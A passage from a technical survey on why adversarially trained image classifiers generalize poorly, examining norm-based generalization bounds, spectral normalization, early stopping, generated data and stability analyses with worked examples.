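A probability margin also differs from the γ in the theorems because it can never exceed 1, however large the weights are, and does not measure the size of the margin relative to the norms. The inverse margin is closer to the theory because it uses the 10th percentile of the training margins instead of their mean. Its correlation of 0.35 has the predicted sign, but this correlation too nearly vanishes when the training losses are similar. Neither result confirms or disproves the role of the margin in the bounds.

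Measures of how sensitive a network is to its inputs are harder to reconcile with the theory. The proofs use the product of spectral norms because it limits this sensitivity, yet networks with higher local sensitivity tend to have slightly smaller robust gaps, with a correlation of −0.23. The length of the loss gradient at clean training inputs has a correlation of −0.42 with the robust gap, or −0.35 among networks with similar training losses.

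### Replacing the product with curvature

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, keep the Frobenius norms from the PAC-Bayes argument but drop the product of spectral norms. In the 2023 proof, the product bounds the damage that noise in the weights could do at any permitted input. They instead estimate how much that noise raises the average training loss.

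Let H_k be the matrix of second derivatives of the robust training loss with respect to the weights in layer k. Its trace, Tr(H_k), adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight. With noise of standard deviation σ_k in that layer, the relevant part of their bound is

$$\sum_k\Big(\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{2\lambda\sigma_k^2}+\sigma_k^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)\Big),$$

where λ is a positive constant. The first term comes from the divergence KL, and the second is the cost of adding noise. If the traces are positive, the best σ_k makes the two equal, and the sum becomes

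$$\sqrt{\frac2\lambda}\,\sum_k\sqrt{\|W_k\|_F^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_k)} .$$

The Weight-Curvature Index is the sum without the constant in front. It solves the rescaling problem, because doubling a layer's weights without changing the function divides the curvature by four. It also adds the layers' contributions instead of multiplying them, so small changes don't compound with depth.

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the index follows the robust gap during training, with more fluctuation on SVHN. The weight norms matter most early on, but the curvature becomes more important after the learning rate drops at epoch 100.

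The agreement is encouraging but doesn't test the bound itself. The derivation approximates the loss by a quadratic function. It also drops a term that compares the trained network with its noisy versions on new data, because Xu and Zhang expect this term to rise and fall with its counterpart on the training data. A generalization bound cannot assume this relation, because it has to control performance on new data. The experiments also follow one architecture over time, and during robust overfitting the gap keeps growing with further training, so even the number of epochs would track it.

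### Correlation and cause

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examines 24 measures of ordinary generalization, using 1.6 million ranking comparisons. No measure works in every experimental condition on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Average scores had hidden some of these failures, which made some measures look more reliable than they were.

The study by Kim and colleagues shows similar variation. When only the number of attack steps in training changes, the spectral product's correlation with the gap averages 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.99. Training used either 1 or 10 steps, so each correlation compares a single pair of networks and is either 1 or −1. An average of 0.11 means the spectral product is larger for the network with the larger gap in about 55% of pairs, barely better than chance.

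*Position* (2025) also proposes that a measure of what causes ordinary generalization should be stable when researchers make modest changes to a network's size, optimizer or stopping point. Generalization itself changes little in these cases, and if the measure does not, it is hard to tell whether it reflects a causal relationship. Products of norms seem likely to fail this requirement in deep networks. If every layer's spectral norm is 2% larger in one training run than in another, the product over 19 layers is 46% larger.

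Larger norms could cause the robust gap, or fitting difficult training examples could cause both. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize a combination, in which difficult examples force the norms up and the large norms then harm generalization. Comparing trained networks cannot separate these possibilities. Limiting the norms directly is a better test, although it also changes how well the network fits the attacked training data.

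### What it would take to make the bounds useful

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that the bounds exceed 10⁹ on CIFAR-10, and they call finding smaller norm-based bounds an open problem for both ordinary and robust learning. More data would not solve this problem, because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n. With the same weights and margin, reducing the robust CIFAR-10 bound to 1 would require about 2 × 10²⁶ training images.

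Smaller norms relative to the margin could remove most of the excess, but the depth and width factors would still leave the bound vacuous. For a 19-layer network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, each with 3,072 input coordinates, these factors keep the main term of the 2023 bound at about 34 or more unless every training example counts as an error. This is true even with the constant set to 1.

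The usual defence of vacuous bounds, which goes back to Bartlett and colleagues, is that they can still allow useful comparisons. The VGG-19 table partly supports this, since the bound rises with the robust gap on all three datasets. But Kim and colleagues found that the spectral product fails to rank robust networks even when they share an architecture, which weakens the defence considerably.

### Can any uniform bound work?

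Nagarajan and Kolter raise a more basic objection, that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning. Uniform convergence bounds the gap for a whole class of functions at once, and even restricting the class to functions that training is likely to produce may not help.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose the first coordinate of an input determines its label and the other coordinates are random noise, distributed symmetrically around zero. Reversing the signs of the noise coordinates gives the input's mirror image, which has the same label and is just as likely. Suppose also that training always produces a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the mirror images of its training points. These are isolated points, so the classifier has no error on its training data, essentially none on new data, and a generalization gap of zero.

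If we replace any subset of the points in a training sample with their mirror images and train on the result, the new classifier is wrong on exactly the original points that we replaced. By choosing which points to replace, we can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the original sample. The class of trained classifiers therefore has a Rademacher complexity of ½, which makes the bound vacuous even though every classifier in the class generalizes perfectly.

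The objection applies fully to the standard gap of 9.21%, which a good theory should show to be small. It is weaker for the robust gap of 51.41%, because that gap is large. A more serious limitation for robust learning is that even a perfectly tight uniform bound could not show that adversarial training selects a function with a large gap.

### Bounds below 100% and their price

*Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for models under adversarial corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2023) gives a non-vacuous bound for adversarial corruptions. Xiao and colleagues describe the bound as designed for stochastic neural networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution instead of using fixed ones.

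This removes the step that loosens the 2023 bound most, which is keeping the noise small enough to preserve every robust margin. A bound for a stochastic network requires only a low average robust loss on the training data, so the noise can be much larger and the KL divergence much smaller.

When the ordinary PAC-Bayes inequality is applied to the robust loss with 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the complexity term is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 6,200. For a term of 30 percentage points, the divergence must be at most about 550. The robust bound for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a divergence of around 10²⁵, if the published value includes the factor of 4 from the proof.

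However, the guarantee covers the average error of the random networks, not the error of the single network that people usually train and use. A strict guarantee also needs an upper bound on the robust training loss, and PGD may underestimate that loss.

Such a bound also cannot be small for networks with a large robust gap. If the complexity term is 30 points, the robust gap of the stochastic network is at most 30 points, with high probability. The adversarially trained VGG-19 has a gap of 59 points, so a 30-point bound cannot hold for it. A non-vacuous bound can show that a suitable stochastic network generalizes under attack, but it does not explain why ordinary adversarial training produces networks that do not.

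## What has narrowed the gap in practice, and did controlling norms do it?

If large norms cause the robust gap, forcing them down during adversarial training should shrink it. Farnia and colleagues tested this in 2018 by capping the spectral norm of every layer, a method called spectral normalization. Yin and colleagues penalised the ℓ1 norm of the weights instead. The gap shrank in both cases, but that can happen either because robust test accuracy rises, which is the aim, or because robust training accuracy falls, which is no benefit by itself.

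### How to cap a spectral norm

Computing the spectral norm of a large matrix W exactly at every training step would be slow, so Farnia and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. The method starts with a random vector u of length 1, multiplies it by W, and rescales the result to length 1 to get v. It then multiplies v by Wᵀ and rescales the result to length 1 to get the next u. As these steps repeat, the length of Wu approaches the spectral norm.

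The 2 × 2 matrix from the first section has spectral norm √45 ≈ 6.708. Starting from u = (1, 0), the first estimate is 5. One round turns u to the direction of (5, 4) and gives an estimate of 6.672. A second turns it to the direction of (41, 40) and gives 6.7078. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of u in the most-stretched direction by 45 and the part in the least-stretched direction by 5, so the most-stretched part soon dominates.

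Weights change little from one training step to the next. Farnia and colleagues therefore keep u between steps and run only one round each time. If the estimate is σ and the cap is β, they replace W with

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\sigma/\beta)} .$$

With β = 1.6, this divides the matrix above by about 4.2 and leaves a matrix of norm 1.2 unchanged. Since the estimate never exceeds the true norm, a layer can end up slightly above its cap.

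A convolutional layer's spectral norm can exceed the Euclidean length of its kernel, the small set of weights that the layer slides across the image, because one pixel affects several outputs. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 1, 1) replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. The kernel's length is √3 ≈ 1.73, but the layer nearly triples a long constant signal. Farnia and colleagues run the power iteration on the whole operation, using convolution in place of W and transposed convolution in place of Wᵀ.

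An earlier method by Miyato and colleagues rescales only the kernel. When Farnia and colleagues tried it on AlexNet with the norm cap β set to 1.6, the two convolutional layers had actual norms of 7.72 and 7.45. The network reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images and 55% on attacked validation images, compared with 92% and 60% when the cap was enforced correctly.

### Test accuracy rose, and training accuracy fell

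Farnia and colleagues tested 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, 32 of them with adversarial training. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, and the networks ranged from one hidden layer of 512 units to AlexNet, Inception and a residual network. For each combination, they tried four to six values of β and chose one using 500 held-out images, with no other regularisation. Their Euclidean attacks had a radius of 5% of the average image norm.

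The table shows selected results for PGM, which takes 15 steps. Each cell gives the accuracy under attack, or the gap, first without the cap and then with it.

| Dataset and network | Attack norm | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 99% → 92% | 50% → 62% | 49 → 30 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ∞ | 99% → 86% | 44% → 54% | 55 → 32 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 53% → 58% | 46 → 42 |
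| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ∞ | 98% → 62% | 48% → 56% | 50 → 6 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | ℓ2 | 99% → 100% | 49% → 55% | 50 → 45 |
| CIFAR-10, residual network | ℓ∞ | 98% → 72% | 44% → 53% | 54 → 19 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | ℓ2 | 57% → 55% | 36% → 46% | 21 → 9 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 100% → 85% | 78% → 81% | 22 → 4 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers | ℓ2 | 100% → 100% | 96% → 97% | 4 → 3 |

Robust test accuracy rose in 27 of the 32 adversarially trained combinations and stayed the same, to the nearest point, in the other five. Across the 20 combinations on CIFAR-10, it rose by 8 points on average, while training accuracy fell by nearly 11. The average gap shrank from about 42 points to 23, so more than half of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy. In the most extreme case, Inception under the ℓ∞ attack, the gap fell by 44 points, but only 8 of those came from higher test accuracy.

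In ordinary training, the cap helped less than in adversarial training, raising test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 2 points on average. It also made an ordinarily trained AlexNet harder to attack, though less so than adversarial training did.

Other regularisers also helped. AlexNet's validation accuracy under PGM was 48% without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral cap. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, improved validation accuracy less than the cap did, even though it lowered training accuracy further, to 84% compared with 92%. This suggests that controlling spectral norms matters more than reducing overall weight size. But Farnia and colleagues tuned the cap on validation data and report only one setting for each alternative. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs without limiting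 its spectral norm, gave half the cap's improvement while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

### The ℓ1 penalty

Yin and colleagues added a penalty to the robust training loss, equal to λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The robust gap fell as λ grew in both of their experiments. In the first, they trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images, as in their experiment on dimension, and repeated this ten times for each pair of λ and ε. In the second, they trained a four-layer ReLU network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the whole MNIST training set, and used PGD both to train it and to measure the gap.

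The experiments with an ℓ1 penalty support the theory's prediction about the gap, but they plot only the gap, so they don't show whether robust test accuracy rose. A penalty strong enough to push every weight to zero would remove the gap and leave a classifier that does no better than guessing.

They also don't show that the ℓ1 norm in particular is the cause. A matrix's spectral norm is never larger than the sum of its absolute entries, so a penalty that keeps this sum small also limits the spectral norm. MNIST is also a weak test for a deep network, because its robust gap is small to begin with.

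### Stopping early

Longer training usually doesn't harm an ordinary classifier, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed on four datasets, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, that it does harm an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaks at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate is first cut, at epoch 100. It then declines to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the robust training loss keeps falling. They call this robust overfitting.

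| Dataset | ℓ∞ attack: best | ℓ∞ attack: end of training | ℓ2 attack: best | ℓ2 attack: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The best figures are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose the best checkpoint.

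Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the end of training is close to the 47% that first drew theorists to the problem. About 8 points of that gap of roughly 50 therefore came from training for too long. Early stopping also accounts for much of what had looked like progress in training methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which seemed well ahead of plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. They also found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched TRADES's best result.

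"Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning" also tested other ways to prevent robust overfitting. Smoother learning-rate schedules and changes in network size did not remove it, and the smoother schedules also lowered peak robust performance. ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights each reduced it to some degree, as did two kinds of data augmentation: cutout, which masks part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. None of these beat early stopping, and combining a weight penalty with early stopping added little. Only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images, did better than early stopping.

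An ℓ2 penalty did no better than early stopping, which casts doubt on the view that large norms are the main cause of the gap. If they were, the penalty should do better, because it acts directly on the Frobenius norms and early stopping does not. However, an early-stopped network may also have smaller norms, since Farnia and colleagues note that weights can grow without limit if training with cross-entropy loss continues. Early stopping could therefore work partly by limiting the norms.

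The finding also affects how to interpret the spectral-normalization results, because Farnia and colleagues compare accuracies at the end of training, when a network without a cap has had time to overfit. On the residual network under the ℓ∞ attack, their cap raised accuracy by 9 points. Rice and colleagues gained 8 points from early stopping in a broadly similar setting, so the cap may do little more than prevent the same overfitting. Comparing it with an early-stopped baseline would show whether it adds anything.

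### Extra and generated data

Adding training images has raised robust accuracy much further. Researchers can collect more real photographs without labels and have a classifier label them. Carmon and colleagues did this in 2019, and RobustBench lists their CIFAR-10 model at 59.53% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that is usually harder to resist than PGD alone.

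The more productive approach uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 results for different numbers of generated images, all under AutoAttack at radius 8/255.

| Generated images | Network | Epochs | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 55.27% |
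| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 800 | 63.96% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2, a transformer | 2,000 | 71.31% |

The networks and training lengths also change from row to row, so the increase of 16 points is not due to the data alone. The increase with the first million generated images is the easiest to attribute to data, because the network in that row is somewhat smaller than the one trained without generated images.

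We can't attribute this to the 1/√n in the bounds, because the theorems assume independent examples from the distribution that produces the test images. The diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, so its images are neither independent of them nor exact draws from the true distribution. If the theorems did apply, using fifty million images, 1,000 times as many as the training set, would make the bounds about 32 times smaller.

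Huang and colleagues found that a diffusion model can improve robustness without supplying any images. During adversarial training, they push the classifier's internal features towards those that the diffusion model computes for the same image. With no generated data, this raised robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%, and accuracy on clean images from 84.62% to 89.18%. With 50 million generated images, it raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%. So part of a generator's benefit comes from general information about images, which the number of training examples does not measure.

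### How large the gap is now

On CIFAR-10, none of these results reaches Bunzel's 75.28%. The gap is at most 25 points for Bunzel's network and at most 28 for the best network of Huang and colleagues. VGG-19, with plain adversarial training, had a gap of 59 points. The true gaps of the newer networks may be well below these limits, because a network trained on millions of generated images need not fit the attacked training images perfectly.

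*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* reports a generalization gap of 2.51 points on CIFAR-100 for its method, HICAT, compared with 14.32 points for an earlier method, UIAT. Both used 50,000 generated images and the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.98% with UIAT and 36.20% with HICAT. If the gaps refer to the same attack, robust training accuracy must have fallen from about 45% to 39%, so again more than half of the narrowing came from a poorer fit to the training data.

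The gap is only 2.51 points, but the network still misclassifies nearly 64% of attacked test images. Almost all of that error is already present on the training set, so even a perfectly tight generalization bound would explain little about why such a network is not robust.

On CIFAR-10, full robustness may also be out of reach at this radius. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which robust accuracy grew with network and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class clearly and people misjudge them too. If that estimate of the ceiling is right, the best current result is about 15 points below it.

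### Smaller norms or a looser fit?

Spectral normalization usually changes both a network's spectral norms and how closely the network fits the adversarially perturbed training images. Early stopping also changes the fit, and it raises robust accuracy without capping the norms. Isolating the effect of the norms therefore requires cases where capping them left training accuracy unchanged.

Five of the deep CIFAR-10 networks in the experiments of Farnia and colleagues come close to this, with training accuracies of 99% or 100% both with and without the cap. The cap raised their robust test accuracy by 0 to 6 points (3 on average), and the two PGM networks among them still had gaps of 42 and 45 points. Taken at face value, these results mean large norms explain only a small part of the gap. The evidence is limited because the published table does not give the caps for these networks, and a loose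 cap would have a small effect.

The evidence that controlling norms narrowed the gap is stronger for shallow networks. With one hidden layer and FGM training, training accuracy stayed at 60% while test accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. With two hidden layers, training accuracy rose from 57% to 66% and test accuracy from 36% to 49%. A looser fit cannot explain either result, because training accuracy did not fall. But the cap may have made these networks easier to train, as the higher training accuracy with two hidden layers suggests.

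On AlexNet, spectral normalization made the bounds for FGM and PGM smaller by a factor of about 100,000, while the measured gaps shrank by only about a third. This suggests that the gap is far less sensitive to the norms than the bounds are. Comparisons between unrelated networks suggest the same, but this evidence is stronger because spectral normalization changes the norms directly.

A stricter approach fixes the norms by design. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews ways to build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so have spectral norm exactly 1. One is the Cayley transform, which turns any square matrix A with Aᵀ = −A into the orthogonal matrix (I + A/2)(I − A/2)⁻¹. Training can then adjust A freely while the layer's norm stays at 1. With ReLU activations between such layers, a change to the network's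 input never produces a larger change in its output.

Orthogonal layers keep the product of spectral norms at 1, but they maximize the other factor in the bounds, the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm. For five square layers of width 500 and 50,000 examples, the main term of the 2023 PAC-Bayes bound is about 70(B + ε)/γ, ignoring constants. The margin in such a network is at most √2 times the input's norm, so the term is at least 49, and the bound is vacuous however well the network generalizes.

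Such networks also have a mixed record in practice. They are certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within some radius can succeed. According to Huang and colleagues, certified defences often slow prediction or resist actual attacks less well than adversarially trained networks, especially those trained with generated data. Lower robust test accuracy doesn't rule out a smaller gap, since a network with strict norm limits may also fit fewer attacked training images. To separate the two effects, one would train networks under several norm limits until they fit the same share of attacked training images, then compare their robust test accuracies.

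## Which explanations of the gap do not rest on weight norms?

Some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Farnia and colleagues trained with capped spectral norms still had robust gaps above 40 points. Other researchers trace the gap to too little data, networks that are too small, how gradient descent behaves on the robust loss, or the kinds of functions that training tends to produce.

### Robust accuracy can need more data

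Schmidt and colleagues study a problem with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input of class y is yμ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The unknown vector μ has length √d, where d is the input dimension, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is a small multiple of d^{1/4}, which is much larger than 1 when d is large.

With high probability, the linear classifier w = yx, built from a single labelled example (x, y), reaches 99% ordinary accuracy because the small contributions of many coordinates add up. Robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack of constant radius ε up to ¼ requires more examples. Averaging the vectors y_ix_i over about ε²√d examples gives a classifier with 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than about ε²√d/ln d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always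 predicting the same class.

A made-up case with CIFAR-10's dimension shows how this produces a gap. Let d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and ε = ½, and let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1. The classifier learned from one example has an ordinary test error of about 1%. It resists every attack on its training example, yet its robust test error is about 99%. Averaging 20 examples lowers the robust test error to about 0.1%.

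The margin formula for linear classifiers explains the difference. The attack reduces every margin by ε‖w‖₁, and noise in each coordinate of w increases ‖w‖₁. With one training example, the reduction is almost twice the average test margin. With 20 examples, most of the noise has averaged out, and the reduction is only 60% of that average.

For the lower bound, let z be the learner's best estimate of μ after n examples. Given the training data, new inputs of class +1 follow a Gaussian centered at z, and those of class −1 follow the same Gaussian centered at −z. If no coordinate of z exceeds ε, the adversary can subtract z from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can separate them. The largest coordinate of z is about √(2 ln d · n)/σ, so the attack works until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 ln d). To compute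 z, the adversary needs the training data but not the classifier.

The extra data needed for robustness depends on how hard the ordinary task is. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the noise in the Gaussian model so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ examples instead of one. Robust accuracy then takes about ε²√(d/n₀) times as many. At ε = ½ and d = 3,072, this factor falls to 1 once n₀ reaches 192, ignoring constants. Learning to classify CIFAR-10 takes far more than 192 images, so the Gaussian model cannot explain the size of that dataset's gap.

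Experiments give more direct support. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and on each dataset, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

### Why MNIST is easier

MNIST has a small robust gap even though the perturbations usually used to attack it have large norms relative to its images. Schmidt and colleagues offer an explanation using a model where each of the d coordinates is either 1 or −1. Each class has a typical pattern of signs, and each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Again, one training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but linear classifiers need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to withstand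 even a weak attack.

A simple nonlinear step removes the need for extra examples. If the classifier first rounds every coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1, attacks of radius below 1 have no effect, and one example is enough for robust accuracy too. Rounding should also help on MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white. Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer in front of their networks, and this greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robust accuracy. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

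Thresholding is also awkward for a norm-based account. For a pixel value x, two ReLU units can compute

$$\frac{\phi(x-0.3)-\phi(x-0.7)}{0.4},$$

which is 0 for every x up to 0.3 and 1 for every x from 0.7 upwards. It therefore cancels any attack of radius 0.3 on a black or white pixel. Between those values its slope is 2.5, so adding this step raises a worst-case bound on the network's stretch while making the network more robust. Spectral norms count the steep part even if no attacked input ever reaches it.

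### Unlabelled data can fill much of the shortage

Resisting an attack largely means giving the same answer throughout a small ball, which a learner can check without knowing the right answer. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, base their argument on this. An attack can succeed only if the classifier is wrong at the original input or changes its answer within the ball, so

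$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;R(f)+\Pr\big[f(x')\ne f(x)\text{ for some }x'\text{ within }\varepsilon\text{ of }x\big],$$

with the error rate as the loss. Only the ordinary risk R(f) involves labels.

In the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues' method needs just one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones. The unlabelled inputs vary most along the line through μ and −μ, so the learner can estimate that line from them. The labelled example then shows which end belongs to which class.

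Carmon and colleagues need fewer unlabelled inputs, as many as the labelled examples that robust learning would otherwise take, up to a constant factor. They train a first classifier on n₀ labelled examples and use it to label the unlabelled inputs. Suppose it is right two times in three. The wrong labels then cancel half of the right ones in the average that estimates μ, which shrinks the estimate to a third of its length but hardly changes its direction. Rescaling a linear classifier does not change its predictions, so the final classifier's robust accuracy can be much higher than the first classifier's standard accuracy.

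The result carries over to real images. On SVHN, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images and lost at most 1 point of robust accuracy. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. In these cases, robust learning mainly lacks inputs rather than labels, which also fits the large gains from generated images.

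### A robust classifier may need a very large network

More data cannot help if no network of the chosen size can be robust on new inputs. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robust training accuracy with the size that robust test accuracy can require. If the perturbation radius is less than a quarter of the distance between the two classes, a ReLU network with about nd weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly classify n training examples of dimension d. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. But for some data distributions, the robust test error stays above a fixed positive constant unless the number of weights grows exponentially with d.

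This holds even when a linear classifier separates the clean data perfectly. The construction places points on a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K positions along each. The last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below ½ for the other, so an ordinary classifier needs only that coordinate. An adversary can set the last coordinate to exactly ½, and then only the grid position distinguishes the classes.

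Li and colleagues let the classes follow any pattern over the grid, so a robust classifier must store all K^{d−1} entries of the pattern. With K = 4, that is about 262,000 entries in ten dimensions and 4^{3,071} in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. Networks of moderate size can produce only a small fraction of all possible patterns, so for most patterns they make robust errors on a constant share of the points. The same argument applies to any model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

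The theorem shows that such distributions exist, but it doesn't show that photographs resemble them. Also, if the pattern in the hard examples is random, a training set contains no information about grid positions outside it, so even a network of unlimited size would fail on them under attack. In that case, the failure is due as much to the shortage of data as to the size of the network.

Real images may have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k, instead of the input dimension d, can be robust, and that some exponential growth in k is unavoidable. They cite earlier work in which about ten numbers were enough to describe an MNIST digit. Their analysis assumes that the adversary stays on the surface, but ordinary pixel attacks usually leave it.

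*Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that, in ordinary training, a network learns simple features first and ignores the more complex robust ones if perturbed data are harder to fit than clean data. This helps explain why ordinary networks lack robustness, but not why adversarially trained networks are robust only on their training data.

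### The robust loss has kinks that make training unstable

Another explanation relies on the stability of the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the expected loss at any input by only a small amount. Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that this amount bounds the expected generalization gap. They also showed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using one random example at a time, is stable if the loss is smooth and convex in the weights and the steps are small.

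The robust loss can have a kink even when the ordinary loss is smooth, and gradient descent can then move nearby weights apart. One example is the loss θx with a single weight θ, a clean input of 0 and a radius of 1. For every fixed input, the ordinary loss is a straight line in θ. The adversary chooses x′ = 1 if θ is positive and x′ = −1 if it is negative, so the robust loss is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. At the weights 0.01 and −0.01, the gradients are 1 and −1, so one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1 moves the weights to −0.09 and 0.09. The distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. On a smooth convex loss, a sufficiently small step never moves two weights farther apart.

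Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, apply known results for losses with kinks. Suppose that a change in the weights alters the loss by at most L times its length. After T steps of size α, replacing one example changes the final weights by at most a constant times

$$L\alpha\sqrt T+\frac{L\alpha T}{n}.$$

For smooth convex losses, the bound has only the term with n. Xing and colleagues construct an example in which adversarial training actually incurs the √T term, even though the ordinary loss is smooth.

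Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, object that this bound stays the same as ε goes to zero, even though adversarial training then becomes ordinary training. They measure the size of the kinks instead. If moving the input by a distance t changes the gradient with respect to the weights by at most L_z·t, the robust loss's gradient jumps by at most η = 2L_z·ε. In the example above, L_z = 1 and ε = 1, so η = 2, and the gradient jumps by exactly that amount.

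Two training runs on datasets that differ in one example can then drift apart by at most αη in a step where both use the same example. With probability 1/n, a step uses the example that differs and adds at most 2αL. For convex losses, this gives

$$\text{expected robust gap}\;\le\;L\Big(\eta+\frac{2L}{n}\Big)\alpha T .$$

At ε = 0 the bound reduces to the one for ordinary training. It grows with the number of steps, so Xiao and colleagues see it as a possible explanation of robust overfitting and of the benefit of early stopping. Averaging the weights from all steps halves the bound. In their experiments with a constant learning rate and radii from 2/255 to 10/255, robust test accuracy fell faster during overfitting at larger radii, as the theory predicts.

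The agreement is only qualitative. Ignoring constants, Xiao and colleagues' bound, which grows in proportion to T, is smaller than Xing and colleagues' √T bound only while √T is below L/η. At 10,000 steps, that requires η to be less than L/100. Once √T exceeds L/η, the √T bound is smaller, so the convex theory gives no reason to expect the gap to keep growing in proportion to T.

The extra terms in both bounds also don't shrink with n, although robust accuracy improves with more data. Xing and colleagues note that their bound would shrink like 1/√n if training took n² steps of size n^{−3/2}. For 50,000 images, this means 2.5 billion steps of size 0.00000009, which they rightly call impractical. They instead propose adding small random noise to the weights and inputs during training, so that training rarely lands on a kink. They prove that this improves stability for linear models and one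 type of two-layer network.

Most of these results also assume a convex loss or a loss with smooth gradients, and ReLU networks have neither. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) relaxes the convexity assumption by using the weak convexity of the robust loss, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of the squared weights makes it convex. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* notes that uniform stability does not depend on the data distribution, so such bounds cannot distinguish an easy dataset from a hard one.

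The attack algorithm may also add instability. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* attributes robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, PGD moves each pixel a full step in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small the gradient is. The FGM bound of Farnia and colleagues becomes very large when gradients are small for much the same reason.

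### Optimisers can favour the wrong norm

Many different weights can fit the same training data under attack, and the optimiser determines which ones training finds. Tsilivis and colleagues connect this choice to robust generalization. They also use norms, but they attribute the gap to the optimiser or the architecture, which can favour a norm that doesn't suit the attack.

Suppose a linear classifier has one training example, x = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1) with label +1, and the attack is ℓ∞ with radius ½. Only the first coordinate carries information about the class. Each of the others is noise that can be 1 or −1.

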